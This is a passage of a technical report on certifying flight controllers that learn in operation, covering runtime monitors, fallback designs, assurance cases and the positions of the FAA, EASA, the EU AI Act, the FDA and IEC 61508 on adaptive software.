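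Rushby also doubts that damage justifies adaptive control. Proponents cite the DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City after losing its hydraulics, but Rushby would rather build a better aeroplane. Rushby sees more appeal in using Simplex to improve trim and reduce gain scheduling on undamaged aircraft, which can need up to 30 sets of gains. The fixed controllers in the fallback would only have to be safe, even if they performed poorly, so engineers could certify far fewer of them and leave the fine adjustment to the learner.

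### Checking neural networks in operation

Engineers can also train a neural network to serve as the safety certificate. A barrier function, for example, assigns a number to every state, and the number is negative for unsafe states. If the controlled system can never move from a state with a positive number to one with a negative number, it stays safe. Proving this for a neural network over the whole state space can take too long.

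*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks only the states the plant could reach in the near future. The monitor needs limits on the control inputs but no access to the controller, so it could work with a learner whose parameters keep changing. It still relies on a correct model of the plant. Each check has to cover two control intervals beyond the time the fallback needs, because one interval passes during the calculation and another before the next result.

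The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a control interval of 100 ms. An existing tool could not verify a certificate with eight layers of 16 neurons within two hours. The runtime check took less than 16 ms per step on average. It found violations of that certificate in 5 of 323 runs when checking 40 steps ahead, and in 164 when checking 200 steps ahead.

The 16 ms is an average. Henzinger and colleagues warn that the calculation can take longer near the edge of the certified region, where the monitor must check many more pieces of the network. A fallback may also have too little time to act there, so an applicant would need a worst-case execution time for those states.

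A safety net avoids this search by storing corrections in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained networks to reproduce the tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises pilots to turn and one that advises them to climb or descend. They then tested the networks on every input in the tables and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if there is none for the current input.

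| System | Inputs the networks got right | Size with stored corrections | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB | 20 microseconds |
| Vertical | 97.77% | 223 MiB | 46 microseconds |

For comparison, a full collision-avoidance system that uses only tables needs at least 4 GiB, though it covers a much wider range of encounters. The combined answers are correct for every input in the simplified tables. For an input between those grid points, the system uses the answer at the nearest point, so the guarantee does not cover how well that answer suits the actual encounter.

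The networks do not change in operation. If a learner updated the vertical system, engineers would have to spend about 28 minutes testing all 36 million inputs again, at 46 microseconds each. A safety net could therefore suit a frozen model with checked updates. It is of little use for a learner that adapts to unforeseen damage, because engineers would need a table of correct answers for the damaged aircraft before the damage occurred.

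## Putting the evidence before a regulator

By this stage an applicant may have a stability proof, a timing analysis, thousands of simulated flights and a tested monitor. A regulator also needs to know how these fit together and what would follow if one of them were wrong. Engineers set this out in an assurance case, which states a claim, gives the argument for it and attaches evidence to each step. Rushby uses the term "safety case" for an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is safe.

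To get most aircraft software approved, the applicant shows that it has met each objective listed in a standard. Such a list draws on decades of experience with ordinary software, but the industry has little comparable experience with controllers that learn in flight. An assurance case lets the regulator inspect the applicant's reasoning, which matters more when there is no settled list to rely on.

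### A case for the pitch controller

For the pitch controller with a learned gain, for example, the main claim is that after an upset of up to 3 degrees, the deviation never exceeds 8 degrees and stays within 1.5 degrees from 8 seconds onwards.

| Supporting claim | Role in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gusts and elevator effectiveness stay within the stated limits | The proof assumes these limits | Flight recordings, wind-tunnel data, icing tests |
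| The limiter keeps the gain between 2 and 9 and its rate of change below 0.02 per second | The proof then holds whatever the optimiser computes | Proof of the limiter's code, tests on the flight computer |
| Within these limits, the deviation peaks at 7.52 degrees at most and is at most 1.48 degrees after 8 seconds | Both numbers satisfy the main claim | Shamma and Athans's theorem, independently checked arithmetic |
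| Delay and structural vibration do not push the deviation past the claimed limits | The proof leaves both out | Delay analysis, hardware tests with added delay |
| If a limit in the first row fails, a proven fallback takes over in time | It covers mistakes in the first row | Proof of the switching rule, takeover tests |

A second engineer can check the mathematics in the third row on paper, but no proof can establish the first row, which is about weather and machinery.

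A reviewer should check the fourth row most carefully. The proof leaves a margin of 0.48 degrees on the overshoot but only 0.02 degrees on the recovery limit, so even a slight effect of delay could invalidate the claim. The real deviation may be well below the proven bound, but the applicant would need a tighter proof that includes the delay to show that. Alternatively, the applicant could relax the recovery limit.

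Doubt about an assumption can outweigh everything else in the case. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of the limits in the first row, and the aircraft would be lost once in 1,000 hours if those limits were wrong. The expected loss rate from this doubt alone is 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the usual target of one in a billion. A fallback that rescues the aircraft in 999 of 1,000 such cases lowers the rate to one in 100 million, still ten times the target. Better gust data would change this rate, but rechecking the proof would not.

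Reviewers also look for conditions that would invalidate a step in the argument. If ice cut the elevator's effectiveness from 2 to 1.5 while the gain was 2, the correction strength would fall to 3, below the range the proof covers. The case then needs evidence that the crew or a monitor would detect the ice.

Even a sound case of this kind is only part of a larger one, because the applicant must also show compliance with airworthiness rules, such as the one on damping.

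### What a learner does to the software objectives

Software on civil aircraft normally has to meet DO-178, a standard from the US body RTCA. Jacklin wrote *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* in 2008, when version B was current. DO-178B sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could cause and sets 66 objectives for Level A (catastrophic) and 28 for Level D (minor).

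Jacklin listed several gaps between this practice and what an adaptive controller would need. There was no certification plan or process guide for such controllers, engineers lacked tools to verify that a learner is stable and converges, and nobody had agreed on how to measure its performance outside normal flight conditions. These gaps affect specific objectives in the standard:

| DO-178B objective | What a learner makes harder |
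|---|---|
| High-level requirements are accurate and verifiable | The requirements must cover gains that nobody chose beforehand |
| Algorithms are accurate | Engineers must analyse every reachable combination of parameters and optimiser memory |
| The program meets its requirements and tolerates abnormal inputs | The same input can produce different outputs, depending on what came before |
| Source code is accurate and consistent, which includes worst-case timing | Running time may change when the learner changes the model |
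| Tests cover the structure of the code | Complete coverage can leave most parameter values untested |

The last row matters because tests can cover every branch of the code even when the learning rule is unstable. For example, the streaming regression rule with a fixed step of 0.3 might be followed by two lines of code that hold the estimate between −5 and 5. Three tests would cover every branch, one where the estimate stays inside the range and one where it crosses each limit. An engineer could run all three with a feature value of 1 and report complete coverage, although the rule is unstable with a feature value of 3.

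DO-178C, the 2011 revision of the standard for airborne software, added objectives for parameter files stored separately from the program. Engineers must show that each file is correct and complete. The parameters an algorithm learns in flight do not exist in any file beforehand, so either these objectives do not apply or nobody can meet them.

### The view that existing objectives suffice

A reasonable contrary view is that the learning rule is ordinary software. Its source code never changes, and it produces the same outputs when given the same starting values and inputs. Its parameters are stored numbers that change with the data, but aircraft have carried software like this for decades, including autopilots that add up past errors and navigation filters that update their estimate of the aircraft's position. On this view, DO-178 covers the code, and the system engineers who write the requirements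 are responsible for stability.

This is persuasive for a learner with a single gain that has a clear physical meaning. An engineer can write a requirement for the gain's range and rate, trace it to the stability claim and test the limiter against it. It is much less persuasive for a deep network that changes thousands of weights, because an engineer can't write a requirement for what any one weight should be.

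The standards bodies have taken the second case as their model. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis by an industry committee, starts from the position that applicants cannot reliably use existing standards for AI. The FAA expects its regulations to be adequate for frozen models, since they only require a system to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable. But it considers the software guidance inadequate even for frozen models, because designers cannot trace learned weights back to requirements.

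Later US studies have narrowed the problem but not settled it. In a 2015 study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues identified certification gaps for each of the main families of adaptive and intelligent algorithms. A 2016 study for the FAA by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues recommended known parameter ranges and a fallback, both of which an applicant can write as ordinary requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current verification methods and still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

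### Why the FAA asks for assurance of the learning itself

The FAA distinguishes learned AI from learning AI by what controls the algorithm. The designer decides what goes into service with learned AI, but the operating environment also shapes the algorithm in learning AI. The FAA therefore wants the assurance for learning AI to "address the learning itself".

It describes two places where that assurance could apply, the operating environment and the learning process. A runtime monitor would belong to the first, and a proof that an update rule keeps its parameters bounded belongs to the second. The FAA thinks new regulations may be necessary, and these could require active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would best suit systems that learn slowly. The F-15's network updated its weights 80 times a second, so an annual inspection would examine one set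 of weights out of billions.

The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer accountable for what an AI system does, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. The designer of an online learning algorithm is therefore accountable for parameter values that may first appear years after approval.

The FAA and NASA have been studying a form of assurance case that could fit such systems. It has three top-level claims, known as the Overarching Properties:

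- Intent: the defined behaviour is what the aircraft actually needs.
- Correctness: the system does what its definition requires, under foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything the system contains beyond that definition has no unacceptable effect.

A stability proof mainly supports correctness. Intent depends on choosing the right numbers in the stability claim. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI, and the F-15's frequency sweeps show why. These manoeuvres were meant only to measure the aircraft's response, but they also changed the network's weights. A proof can help with innocuity if it covers every value the weights can reach, including values that useful adaptation would never need.

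The FAA has also prepared a question for anyone who relies on a fallback: if the fallback can guarantee safety, why is it not the primary system? An applicant might answer that the fallback flies less precisely, burns more fuel or recovers more slowly. The applicant needs evidence for this, because otherwise the learner adds risk without a benefit.

The United States has no general method of compliance for learning AI. In its roadmap, signed in July 2024, the FAA made such a method a lower priority and expected it to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until after mid-2027. For learned AI in highly critical functions, the FAA thought harmonised methods might be possible in three to five years.

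Meanwhile, applicants and the FAA settle the criteria for each project in an issue paper and record the result as special conditions. The FAA encourages companies to begin with functions whose failure would do little harm, or with experimental aircraft and small drones. It thinks Level D may be enough on a small drone, even for a system that could cause loss of control. An applicant could build up a record for a learner on small drones, but that record would provide little evidence of how the learner behaves on an airliner with a flexible wing.

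### A draft standard for models that stay frozen

Many applicants are waiting for an industry standard that SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe are writing together, which is why it has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324. It adds a process for machine learning to the existing standards for systems, software and hardware.

In August 2025, the committee described its seventh draft to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first issue would cover only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning (from examples with known correct answers), and only up to Level C, where a failure has a "major" effect. Flight controls whose failure could destroy an aircraft belong at Level A, two levels higher. The committee presented the ban on online learning as a deliberate way to limit risk.

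It also stated that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That makes sense for a frozen model, but a model that keeps learning could be correct at take-off and wrong an hour later, so the verdict would have to apply to every version of the model that learning might produce.

The first ballot on ED-324 drew about 1,800 comments. The committee planned to publish the document in June 2026, but the date has slipped. As of early December 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers, has a target of June 2027. The page lists no document on learning in operation.

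The new standard may not govern every adaptive controller, because one that adjusts a single gain may not count as machine learning. The applicant would then return to DO-178C and the system-level guidelines, under which the contrary view described above is most likely to be accepted. But the FAA may still treat the controller as learning AI, so the applicant should agree on the classification with the regulator before writing the case.

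### EASA's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is further along with formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft for public comment that it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, the draft covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. The site also reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to connect the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements of this kind.

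EASA explains in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry, that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Organisations would instead train models offline and release updates through controlled, documented changes, keeping the model frozen between checked updates. EASA also speaks of "initially" limiting how critical an AI function may be, and describes the ban on adaptive learning in safety-related systems as one of several deliberate boundaries. This wording leaves room for a later change but gives no date.

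The second document is EASA's AI concept paper, guidance that the agency uses to prepare future rules. Proposed Issue 03 appeared on 3 June 2026 and, according to EASA (2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announced additions do not include learning in operation. Engineers can run reinforcement learning entirely in a simulator and freeze the result before the first flight, so its inclusion does not provide for a controller that learns in flight.

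The previous issue, from March 2024, suggests what EASA would want. Christensen and colleagues summarise it as requiring applicants to provide numerical bounds on how well a model generalises, and evidence that its behaviour is stable and robust throughout its operating domain, including in rare and extreme conditions. Testing alone cannot provide this, since no finite set of tests covers all possible inputs.

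Here, a model is "stable" if small changes in its input or training data barely change its output. This property, like algorithmic stability, is separate from closed-loop stability, so an applicant needs evidence of both.

In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that a regulator could put to applicants. Several would be hard to answer for an online learner, including how the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions and connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator detects falling performance and drifting data after deployment. EASA's description of AI assurance also includes configuration control, a record of exactly which version is in service. For an online learner, that record would have to contain the learning rule, the limits, the starting values and a log of the parameters.

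The same paper offers a principle for AI-based tools that applies well to proofs. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if engineers rely on the output without such a check. For example, if an AI system or a numerical solver finds the Lyapunov function for a stability claim, and a separate, simple program checks the result exactly, the applicant may not have to qualify the AI system or solver.

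The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can follow their inputs, processing and decisions. A learner with a handful of parameters and a log could probably meet that requirement, since an investigator could replay the flight and watch each gain change. A large network's log would be just as complete but much harder to interpret.

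### The EU AI Act on systems that continue to learn

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is more permissive than EASA's proposal. It allows some high-risk AI systems to keep learning in service and sets conditions for them in two places.

Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later operations, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. It also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A stability proof is relevant to both requirements. In a closed loop the output always influences later inputs, and an input-to-state stability bound limits how far an output error can move the plant's state. The bound does not show that the outputs are free of bias, since a controller could hold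 a pitch error of 1 degree forever and still satisfy it.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the Act's procedure for checking compliance, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. That documentation must also explain the technical means of keeping the system compliant.

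For the pitch controller, the predetermined change could be "the gain may take any value between 2 and 9, moving by at most 0.02 per second". The stability proof covers that whole range, so it would support the claim that the system remains compliant at any gain within it. If a software release let the gain reach 12, the change would fall outside the description and the exemption would no longer apply.

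But aircraft manufacturers can't use this exemption directly, because the Act leaves aviation products to aviation law. Article 108 requires the rules made under that law to take account of Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which EASA's proposal responds to. That section includes Article 15's requirement to control feedback loops, but not the provision in Article 43 that lets a system keep learning after approval.

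### Change plans for medical devices

The FDA has a similar provision for medical devices. Since 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission each time. The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, asks for three parts:

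1. a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify and validate each one
2. a modification protocol, which sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users
3. an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The plan can include updates that software makes automatically and that differ between devices or patients, which in principle comes close to learning in operation. The protocol is hard to apply, however, because a device that changes every few minutes cannot wait for a new evaluation on clinical data before each change. The manufacturer would have to show beforehand that every permitted change is acceptable, or build the acceptance test into the device.

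A stability proof could support the impact assessment by showing that no permitted change can make the dosing loop unstable, but it could not replace evidence that patients do well. For an insulin pump, a bound on blood glucose also depends on meals, exercise and illness, which vary more than gusts on an aircraft and are harder to measure.

Some adaptation may need no plan. The FDA cleared the iLet insulin system with its adaptive dosing algorithm already in place, so the algorithm's continual adjustments are part of normal operation. For this device, the FDA has accepted the medical counterpart of the view that a learner's parameters are ordinary stored numbers.

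### Industrial functional safety

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics in industry, is stricter about adaptation. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 2 allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and level 4 at most one in 100 million. The 2010 edition grades software techniques for each level. It makes no recommendation for or against AI-based fault correction or dynamic reconfiguration, in which the software rearranges itself after a fault, at level 1, and marks both "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

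A controller that relearns its gains after damage comes close to both descriptions. "Not recommended" does not mean banned, but a developer who uses such a technique has to justify it during safety planning and agree the justification with the assessor. A stability proof is an obvious part of that justification. The standard also lists formal proof as a method for verifying software and recommends it most strongly at level 4, so a proof that the code enforces its parameter limits fits existing practice.

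### Where each framework could use a stability proof

The last column of the table is an inference from what each text requires.

| Framework | Learning in operation | What a stability proof could support |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and system-level guidelines | No specific provision | The accuracy of the algorithm. Under the formal methods supplement, DO-333, proofs about the code can replace some tests |
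| FAA roadmap | Research topic, with criteria for each project | Assurance of the learning itself, mainly the correctness claim |
| ARP6983/ED-324, 2025 draft | Excluded | Nothing for a learner. For a frozen model, system-level evidence about the loop it controls |
| EASA proposal 2025-07 | Not permitted at this stage | The same as for ARP6983/ED-324, alongside separate evidence about the model |
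| EU AI Act, outside aviation | Permitted under conditions | Control of feedback loops (Article 15) and the limits of predetermined change (Article 43) |
| FDA change plans | Possible within an authorised plan | Part of the impact assessment |
| IEC 61508 | AI-based fault correction not recommended above level 1 | The justification that the developer agrees with the assessor |

In every row where a proof could help, its value depends on how the applicant words the result. "The learner is stable" matches none of these requirements. An FAA engineer could trace a requirement worded as "the deviation stays below 8 degrees for every gain between 2 and 9, in gusts of up to 1 degree per second squared." Outside aviation, an assessor under the AI Act could use the same wording as a limit on predetermined change.
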